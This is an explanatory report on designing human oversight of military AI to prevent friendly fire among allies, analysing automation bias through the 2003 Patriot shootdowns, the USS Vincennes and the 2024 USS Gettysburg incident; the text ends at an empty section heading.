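# Designing human oversight of military AI to prevent miscalculation among allied forces

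## What allied miscalculation is and how a machine-aided decision to fire is made

Human oversight of military AI consists of the arrangements people use to direct, check and, if necessary, stop machines that help find targets, plan operations or fire weapons. When several countries fight together, one purpose of this oversight is to prevent miscalculation, which means a decision to use or withhold force based on a wrong belief about who someone is, what they intend, or what one's own side has authorised.

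*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems in service since the 1980s, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can track an incoming aircraft or missile and launch an interceptor without human input. Newer machines include decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and offers identifications, targets or plans for a person to accept or reject. One of these, the Maven Smart System, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

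### Three forms of miscalculation among allies

The simplest form of allied miscalculation is mistaken identity, in which a crew or its computer takes an ally for an enemy. The result is friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or an ally's forces. US Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft this way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs American autonomous weapons, defines a broader category, "unintended engagement", as the use of force against any person or object that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes attacks on civilians as well as allies, but not the reverse mistake, in which a crew takes an enemy for a friend and holds its fire.

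Allies can also act on false information that they share. Suppose one country's radar reports a hostile aircraft where there is none, and the report appears on the screens of four other countries. The matching reports look like confirmation, but they all come from one radar. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how AI strains alliances, warns that flawed data from one member can spread through a whole alliance's operations. An adversary who wants to plant false data will look for the member with the weakest safeguards.

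Unauthorised commitment differs from both because the error is one of permission, and the target may be a real enemy whom the crew has identified correctly. It occurs when a shared system fires, or a computer-drafted plan assigns a mission, and a coalition member becomes party to an act of force it never approved. Governments worried about being drawn into an ally's war long before AI. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* argues that the new element is speed, because faster detection and targeting leave less time for the consultation through which allies usually settle disagreements over the use of force.

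Such an act can mislead the adversary too. The adversary sees a missile and perhaps where it came from, but not the allies' earlier argument. It may reasonably infer that the whole coalition has decided to escalate, and may retaliate against the member that objected. An explanation that the software fired by mistake would be hard to believe. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* considers the reverse case, in which a rival blames an attack on a flawed algorithm, and finds that existing doctrine and law generally do not address how allies should respond. An adversary might also provoke an accident deliberately. In June 2026 the office of US Senator Gallego published questions to the Pentagon, including whether it had assessed efforts to cause or exploit autonomous-weapon incidents to undermine American basing and overflight rights. The evidence for unauthorised commitment is weaker than for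 mistaken identity. It comes mainly from alliance theory and past political disputes, not from a documented case of an automated system drawing an ally into a fight.

### One unknown aircraft, from detection to cease-fire

People make many of the important choices before any aircraft appears. Commanders issue rules of engagement, which set out when, where and against whom force may be used. Governments add national caveats, which limit what their own forces or data may do in a coalition. One country might let its battery defend a base but forbid it to fire across a border. Commanders also settle who holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit fire at a particular target. Under *Counterair Operations*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for controlling the air, the area air defence commander may delegate that authority to a control and reporting centre, a radar and command post responsible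 for one sector. Where the means of identification are poor, that centre may be the lowest tactical level allowed to authorise fire. Someone has to turn each of these rules and caveats into a computer setting before it can affect what the machine does.

Detection is mostly automated. A radar sends out pulses, and software separates the echoes of aircraft from those of birds, rain and hills. The operator chooses which sectors to search and how strictly to filter the echoes. An ally's radar aircraft can also detect low-flying objects that the curve of the earth hides from a battery on the ground.

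The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, which is its record of one detected object's position, speed and presumed identity. It may also delete tracks. AEGIS's Drop-Track setting, for example, removes objects from the display when they meet preset criteria for false returns, such as echoes from weather. This reduces clutter on the screen, but nobody can question a track once it has been removed.

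Tracks from allies arrive over tactical data links, which are radio networks that carry computer-readable messages. The best known in NATO is Link 16, which is encrypted and resistant to jamming. Participants take turns to transmit in time slots of less than a hundredth of a second. Aircraft and ships report their own position and identity, and units also report what their sensors have found. A self-report is much stronger evidence of identity than another unit's judgment, but an ally without a working terminal or the right encryption keys cannot send one. Two radars may also report the same aircraft in slightly different places. Software is supposed to merge these reports, but when it fails, one aircraft appears as two, perhaps with a friendly label on only one. A person then has to notice and correct the duplicate.

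These tracks feed the common operating picture, a shared display of where friendly, hostile and unknown forces are. Its inputs can vary widely in quality. Ukraine's Delta system, as CSIS describes it, combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through chatbots. A symbol on such a map may therefore be based on a radar measurement from a second ago or a person's observation from ten minutes ago. The U.S. Air Force calls the management of data links among participating nations vital for combat identification, so a faulty link can lead to misidentification.

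An ally is most at risk during identification. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer proves little, since the transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code, or the equipment sending the query may be faulty. Suppose, for example, that 49 friendly aircraft and one hostile aircraft cross a sector, and that friendly transponders answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, about 2.5 friendly aircraft will fail to answer, so a silent aircraft has only about a 29 per cent chance of being hostile. That chance falls further as the coalition's control of the air grows, because a larger share of the aircraft are friendly.

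Military planners knew about the weakness by 1991. A US Navy training manual from that year, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF equipment could malfunction and advised sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct response came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In November 2001 the Pentagon's requirements council ordered work to strengthen procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF then in use. This led to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four services, which they approved in December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq.

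Because of these gaps, the computer also compares the track's speed, location, course and electronic emissions with stored profiles. The operator can check flight schedules, radio the aircraft or ask a fighter pilot to look at it. Allies hold much of the decisive information, above all the knowledge that one of their own aircraft is returning damaged, late or off its planned route.

Software can calculate when the object will reach the defended area and whether an interceptor can hit it in time, but it is much less reliable at judging the pilot's intent. In its review of AI decision support for commanders, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. The person with engagement authority must therefore judge intent, apply the rules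 of engagement and check that no caveat prevents the engagement. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that air defence operators may have only seconds to authorise force, which is too little time for real deliberation.

During the engagement, the computer calculates the intercept and guides the missile. The operator has either ordered the shot or declined to stop it. Neighbouring units exchange messages so that two batteries do not fire at the same target and friendly aircraft stay out of the way.

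An order to stop an engagement is difficult to design. In American air defence usage, "cease fire" means that a unit fires no more missiles at the target, but those already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires the crew to prevent missiles in flight from reaching the target if technically possible. An ally who orders "cease fire" after a missile has been launched may therefore not save the aircraft. The order must also travel from whoever recognises the mistake, often the pilot's own national controllers, through the coalition's command posts to the right crew before the missile reaches the aircraft.

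### Rules, learned models and autonomous weapons

Most of the machinery in this sequence is conventional rule-based automation. Engineers write explicit conditions, and the computer applies them. For example, a rule may classify an object as a ballistic missile if it exceeds a certain speed on a certain descending path. The best-documented accidents, including those of 2003, involve this kind of system. Its errors can be surprising, but an investigator can usually find the rule that produced them.

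In machine learning, by contrast, developers train a model on examples, such as thousands of images of missile sites, and the model extracts patterns that nobody wrote down. It tends to fail when conditions differ from its training data, and its users may struggle to find out why. Large language models are machine-learning systems that produce text, which makes them useful for summarising reports or drafting a course of action (a proposed plan with forces, timing and routes). CSET warns that they can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. A staff officer who reads a fluent but wrong plan may have nothing on the same page to check it against, unlike a radar operator, who can at least compare a wrong symbol with speed and altitude.

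Bode sorts decision-support systems into those that describe a situation by organising data, those that predict what will happen, and those that prescribe what to do next. A false description can cause errors in everything based on it. A prescription also includes a judgment about what the commander ought to want.

An autonomous weapon is defined by its function rather than the technology inside it. The U.S. Department of Defense applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. Such a weapon need not use machine learning. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s. CSIS has proposed extending the definition to software that picks targets and directs other weapons. This is not current policy,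 though a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The proposal has some merit for coalitions, since allies may share targeting software while each keeps its own launchers.

### Approving, supervising and letting go

A military can divide authority between a person and a weapon in three broad ways. Under human approval of each action, often called "human in the loop", the weapon fires only after a person approves. Under supervised automation, or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. Under full autonomy, the machine selects and attacks targets with no one supervising. The American directive classifies weapons slightly differently. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon counts as a type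 of autonomous weapon.

Changing a setting can move a single system from one of these arrangements to another. Kahn and colleagues describe the following modes for Patriot and AEGIS.

| Patriot mode | AEGIS counterpart | Who identifies the track | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic identification | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track settings | Computer | Operator |
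| Semiautomatic engagement | Auto SM | Computer, which also flags threats | Operator |
| Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | Computer | Computer, unless a person halts it |

How a weapon is used depends on policy as much as engineering. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator has had to make the final decision on each attack. An ally therefore cannot tell from a system's capabilities alone how its owner will use it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often cite such a requirement. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from its special senior review.

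An operator can also approve firing with hardly any judgment, for example when the computer has already labelled the track hostile and the operator has five seconds and no other evidence. Bode calls this kind of control nominal. Having a person "in the loop" is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what that person can see and how long they have to decide.

### Relying on the machine too much or too little

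Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. An operator might confirm a shot at a returning allied jet because the screen marks it as a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A crew might let an attacking drone through because the system labeled it friendly and sounded no alarm.

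Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. An operator who has seen two false alarms in a week might dismiss a later alarm that is real. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of bias against automation because AEGIS correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported it descending. The example is imperfect because the crew seem to have misread the display under stress rather than considered its data and rejected them.

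Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in a given situation warrants. A well-calibrated operator might accept the computer's classification of a fast object on a steep ballistic path, but ask for a second source when the same computer marks a slow, silent aircraft as hostile near a route that allied pilots use to return to base.

Allies may start with different levels of trust in artificial intelligence. In a 2018 survey that *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* cites, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan trusted it, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. The survey is old and did not test trained crews, so it cannot predict how an operator from any of these countries would treat a particular alert. But the differences give planners a reason to measure how much each national contingent relies on the system before giving them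 all the same screen.

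## What the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about supervising automation

The US Army went into Iraq in March 2003 assuming that Patriot crews would catch the computer's mistakes in classifying tracks. Earlier tests had exposed these mistakes, but Hawley (2007) concluded from the system's test reports, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that the Army had never checked whether crews could catch them. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.

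Patriot crews in the war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not to attack aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. Of the 11 engagements by US batteries, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

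Friendly fire made up 18 per cent of US Patriot engagements, although Patriot hit only two coalition aircraft in some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries deployed under that traffic, the board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill someone.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Tornado was the second aircraft of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet. The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF Board of Inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

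The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar began to track the Tornado. The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, although the known threat from Iraq was much narrower. A jet descending towards its runway met those criteria, and the crew saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

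The crew's IFF query was a weaker check than it appeared, because the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for classifying a missile. The crew were largely repeating a test that the missile symbol already reflected, and they had no independent evidence against that classification.

The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was not responding. Ground staff had tested its encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, and some failures of that kind triggered no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for flying home with a failed transponder, but could use them only if they knew about the fault.

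Coalition aircraft also carried Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought this made the accident more likely. It did not establish that the Tornado could have answered in Mode 1 without a working power supply.

The battery also lacked voice and data links to battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery that had those links. The board thought that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working. Someone who could see both aircraft flying a published return route would have had good reason to doubt the missile symbol.

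Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute, Hawley gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes from the first classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, but the board's is the best supported. The time available matters for design because the board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

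US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The two findings are compatible, but the British one is more useful to someone writing rules for a coalition, because transponders will continue to fail. The battery was under "weapons tight" orders, which The Cove describes as permitting fire only at targets identified as hostile. This restriction gave the Tornado little protection once the computer's label served as the identification.

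Some of the causes lay outside the battery. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the Ministry of Defence summary suggests that it might have taken a different route if planners had allowed for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries. Responsibility was also split between the coalition's air operations centre, which had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander, who had operational command of the Army's batteries. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command called for every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and answer with a control authority after take-off, a check that could have revealed the Tornado's fault in time to act on it.

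### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, an American Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an AGM-88 missile that damaged the radar, Fox News reported from Central Command's headquarters in Qatar. Nobody was hurt. The AGM-88 is an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the other battery's crew thought they were facing when they shot down the Tornado.

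The Defense Science Board recorded that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, so the pilot may have been in danger from his own side. It is unclear from public accounts whether the crew would have fired.

Other pilots had similar scares. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard, drop radar-confusing chaff and call radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. A battery can therefore cause a miscalculation before it fires, because a pilot who detects its radar lock but cannot tell whose radar it is has good reason to assume it is hostile.

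### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed ten days later.

Two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command post entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident, according to a Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command post then ordered a launch,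 which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

Hawley gives a different account of that order. The tactical director at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the incident, reports much the same sequence from unnamed Army sources. If this version is right, a person controlled the last step before launch but never deliberately decided to fire, because in automatic mode an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

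The accounts also disagree about what caused the track on the screen. Central Command said the crews mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no ballistic missile, homed in on the F/A-18. The disagreement may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. In either case, the agreement between the batteries was poor confirmation, because similar radars and software can make the same mistake about the same aircraft or suffer from the same interference.

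The crew could have opened a console tab to check whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. But Riggs writes that the symbol came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position, and that the interceptors launched before anyone opened the tab.

The Army also had a warning that it could have shared without any new technology. According to an internal report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but this news never reached the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father complained that the Army had not told Navy and Air Force pilots about the danger either.

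### A crew that adds nothing to the computer's judgement

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how the Army had got into this position. He worried about what he called the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

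They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests showed that the software misclassified tracks, but upgrades did not fully correct the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. The way the Pentagon buys and tests software contributed to this. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident in the system than the test results justified. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

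Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. If a computer wrongly labels ten friendly aircraft as hostile and the crew approves every hostile label, all ten come under fire, just as they would with no crew. A crew that rejects four of the wrong labels spares four aircraft, but this benefit can be offset if it also rejects correct labels and lets real missiles through. The value of the human check depends on how often the crew rejects wrong labels and how often it rejects correct ones. The number of buttons a person must press does not directly affect either rate.

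Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semiautomatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to engage a wrongly identified track. That approval was nominal because training had taught the crews to trust the computer's label. The Tornado shootdown fits this description well.

Hawley had a stake in the question, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. His study also reconstructed two accidents, so it cannot show how often crews with the same training correctly rejected a false track. But the Defense Science Board, which took evidence from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and the manufacturers, independently found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators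 more control.

Better training alone may not be enough, because watching a reliable machine is hard for anyone. Vane summed up the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since they can write down an event without thinking about what it means.

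Attention is only part of the difficulty. A person who directs each engagement builds a mental picture of who is in the sky and how the system will respond. Someone who only monitors has less reason to build that picture but suddenly needs it when the machine goes wrong. Hawley and colleagues argue that designers often make this worse by giving operators whatever tasks were too difficult or expensive to automate. Together, these tasks may not form a job that anyone can understand.

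The Patriot crews in 2003 were paying attention to the threat they expected, so boredom in the narrow sense does not explain the shootdowns very well. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol at once and queried it, and Riggs describes the batteries near Karbala as on high alert after intelligence briefings had predicted chemical attacks there. But the crews lacked an understanding of the friendly traffic around them and of the ways their own computer could be wrong, and an alarm to keep operators awake would not have given them that understanding.

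### A setting for a different war

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once an operator gave permission, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be little friendly traffic to hit. Patriot operates lower, among airliners, allied jets and clutter. Hawley recalls that when the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

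Patriot crews switched to automatic against Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and intercepting them is too complicated, for a person to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Treating delay as the main danger makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when most fast objects heading for the battery are hostile and a few seconds' hesitation can lead to many deaths. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy. At that ratio, even an accurate classifier will produce a large share of false alarms about friendly aircraft. Waiting had become much safer for most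 tracks, but the software, displays and training were still designed as if delay were the main danger.

Turning the automation off would not have been a good answer either, because Iraq did fire ballistic missiles and commanders feared chemical warheads. Reserving automatic fire for ballistic missiles would not have helped, because the computer had classified the F/A-18 as one. Hawley criticizes the automatic mode for giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. A corridor has the advantage of not depending on a working transponder or an alert crew.

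The same settings can therefore be right one week of a campaign and wrong the next. Someone has to be responsible for noticing when they become wrong, and in a coalition that person needs to know how many allied aircraft are flying as well as how many enemy missiles are left.

### Patriot, AEGIS and the USS *Vincennes*

The Navy's AEGIS has comparable automatic functions, but the Navy organises its operators differently. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified officers and sailors on an AEGIS ship help identify a track, and that they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training makes them personally responsible for the result. In a Patriot battery, two people in a van ran the engagement. After 2003 the Army tested a larger coordination centre for Patriot battalions, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre of an AEGIS cruiser.

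Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured decisions by the machine, while the Navy's favoured decisions by people. The comparison is useful because the technology is so similar, but it cannot show which approach is safer. They do not say how many times AEGIS ships have engaged aircraft or missiles, so there is no error rate to compare with Patriot's 18 per cent. Their main evidence of the Navy's attitude, the 1991 manual warning of faulty IFF equipment, also dates from three years after AEGIS's worst accident.

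In that accident, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, during the war between Iran and Iraq. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew misreported the airliner's climb as a descent and took it for a military aircraft, although AEGIS had identified it as civilian.

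This error was the opposite of the one in the Patriot cases, in which the computer was wrong and the crews believed it. But in both situations, the crews expected an attack, had little time, and mistook an ambiguous aircraft for the threat they had been warned about. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have helped the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner. Before firing, both crews needed to check their belief against a physical measurement, such as the aircraft's speed or whether it was climbing.

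### When crews held their fire

People did stop some mistaken engagements in 2003. Before the invasion, Riggs was in a Patriot command post in Kuwait when the screens showed an incoming missile. An employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. On the night White died, the computer also relabelled the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A battery about 100 miles further south had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had killed White saw 15 missile tracks at once and had lost contact with their command post. The officers had the authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

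These cases rest largely on unnamed sources, but they suggest that operators need time or information beyond what is on the screen to veto an engagement reliably. The southern battery had more time because it was further from the supposed target, and its officers used that time to check the flight data. The Raytheon employee appears to have known something that the screen did not show. The officers who ignored 15 tracks had neither advantage. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, so ignoring them was probably right, but a crew that has stopped believing its warnings would also ignore a real missile.

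Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, but this safeguard proved even less dependable. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had failed to abort the missile fired at the F/A-18. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the evidence looked clear only afterwards. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), the Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called "Weapon Safe", which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Making a launcher ready no longer amounts to permission to fire, as it did when the tactical director was caught out. This change alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did consent. To give crews more information for this decision, the Army also added satellite radio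 links between battalion command posts and the headquarters responsible for identification and engagement, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

During the war, after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every shot. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, so it hit no more friendly aircraft. But a distant controller often cannot approve a shot in the time a ballistic missile allows, and Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the war did not show how much the order had weakened missile defence.

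## What the friendly-fire losses of 2024 to 2026 add

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target and the other narrowly missed. As in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the crew had mistaken returning friendly jets for incoming missiles. But *Gettysburg* was an AEGIS ship, whose crew the Navy trains to identify tracks for themselves, and the captain decided to fire, so putting people in charge of the decision did not prevent the mistake.

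The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025, so this loss is much better documented than the two that followed in 2026, over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz.

### Before *Gettysburg* fired

*Gettysburg* coordinated air defence for the carrier strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts). Yet the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had also cut the group's planned ten-day exercise before deployment to two days. A strike group official told investigators, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration."

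The ship reached the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the group's first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen, three days later. Its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. Fabey writes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the group then spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones. Commanders diverted some of the strike jets to help, and the captain of *Gettysburg* was surprised enough to call superiors and object.

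Meanwhile, the ship's main sources of information about friendly aircraft were failing. Its Link 16 connection had been dropping out for weeks, and on the night of the strike it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., Air Force Times reports. The IFF equipment intermittently displayed old replies, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted code), or failed to match replies to the tracks that the group's ships build from pooled radar data. Investigators also listed a problem with the position and identity reports that friendly units send over Link 16.

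Radar coverage was poor as well. The crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage while the ship's helicopter was landing, until shortly before the engagements. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft flying overhead, also had a radar fault.

The watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Crew members had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. People aboard the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so when two more appeared as "unknown", the team took them for cruise missiles.

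The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked links to headquarters, whereas *Gettysburg* had its equipment and the crew thought it was working. Investigators described the crew's assumption as "expectation and false belief".

The difference matters because a missing reply carries no information when the IFF set sending the query is broken. In the earlier example of 50 aircraft, one of them hostile, a missing reply raised the chance that an aircraft was hostile from 2 to about 29 per cent. If the querying set has failed completely, every aircraft appears silent, and the chance stays at 2 per cent. Hostile missiles were much more common in the Red Sea that night, but an operator who did not know about the fault would still have given the silence too much weight.

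The ship apparently also had an automatic safeguard. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, explains that the missile system sends a Mode 5 query before any shot and will not fire if it receives a valid reply. If so, the safeguard protected friendly aircraft only while IFF worked. Engineers could make the system refuse to fire whenever IFF fails, but then a broken component would leave the ship defenceless against real missiles. A better option is to alert the crew as soon as IFF becomes unreliable and include that warning in every watch handover.

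### Two missiles and almost five minutes without an order

At about 11.25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, which was already the 22nd in the Red Sea, the ship launched its first missile at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. The two crew members saw the launch and assumed the target was a Houthi drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

The crew of a second F/A-18, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. *Gettysburg*'s crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, and public accounts do not include the reason.

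The first person on the strike group's staff to notice the problem was its military lawyer, who saw friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who ran the staff's watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

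Investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, so someone had to recognise the mistake, decide to act and get an order through to the cruiser in less than that. An order came after five minutes, but even one after two minutes would have been too late for the second jet.

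A warning that must pass through a watch captain and an admiral will often arrive too late. One remedy is to let anyone who hears a credible friendly-fire call halt the engagement and explain afterwards. A mistaken halt during a missile attack can lead to the loss of the ship, but the risk is smaller if the halt applies to only one track or sector.

### A wrong decision and faulty equipment

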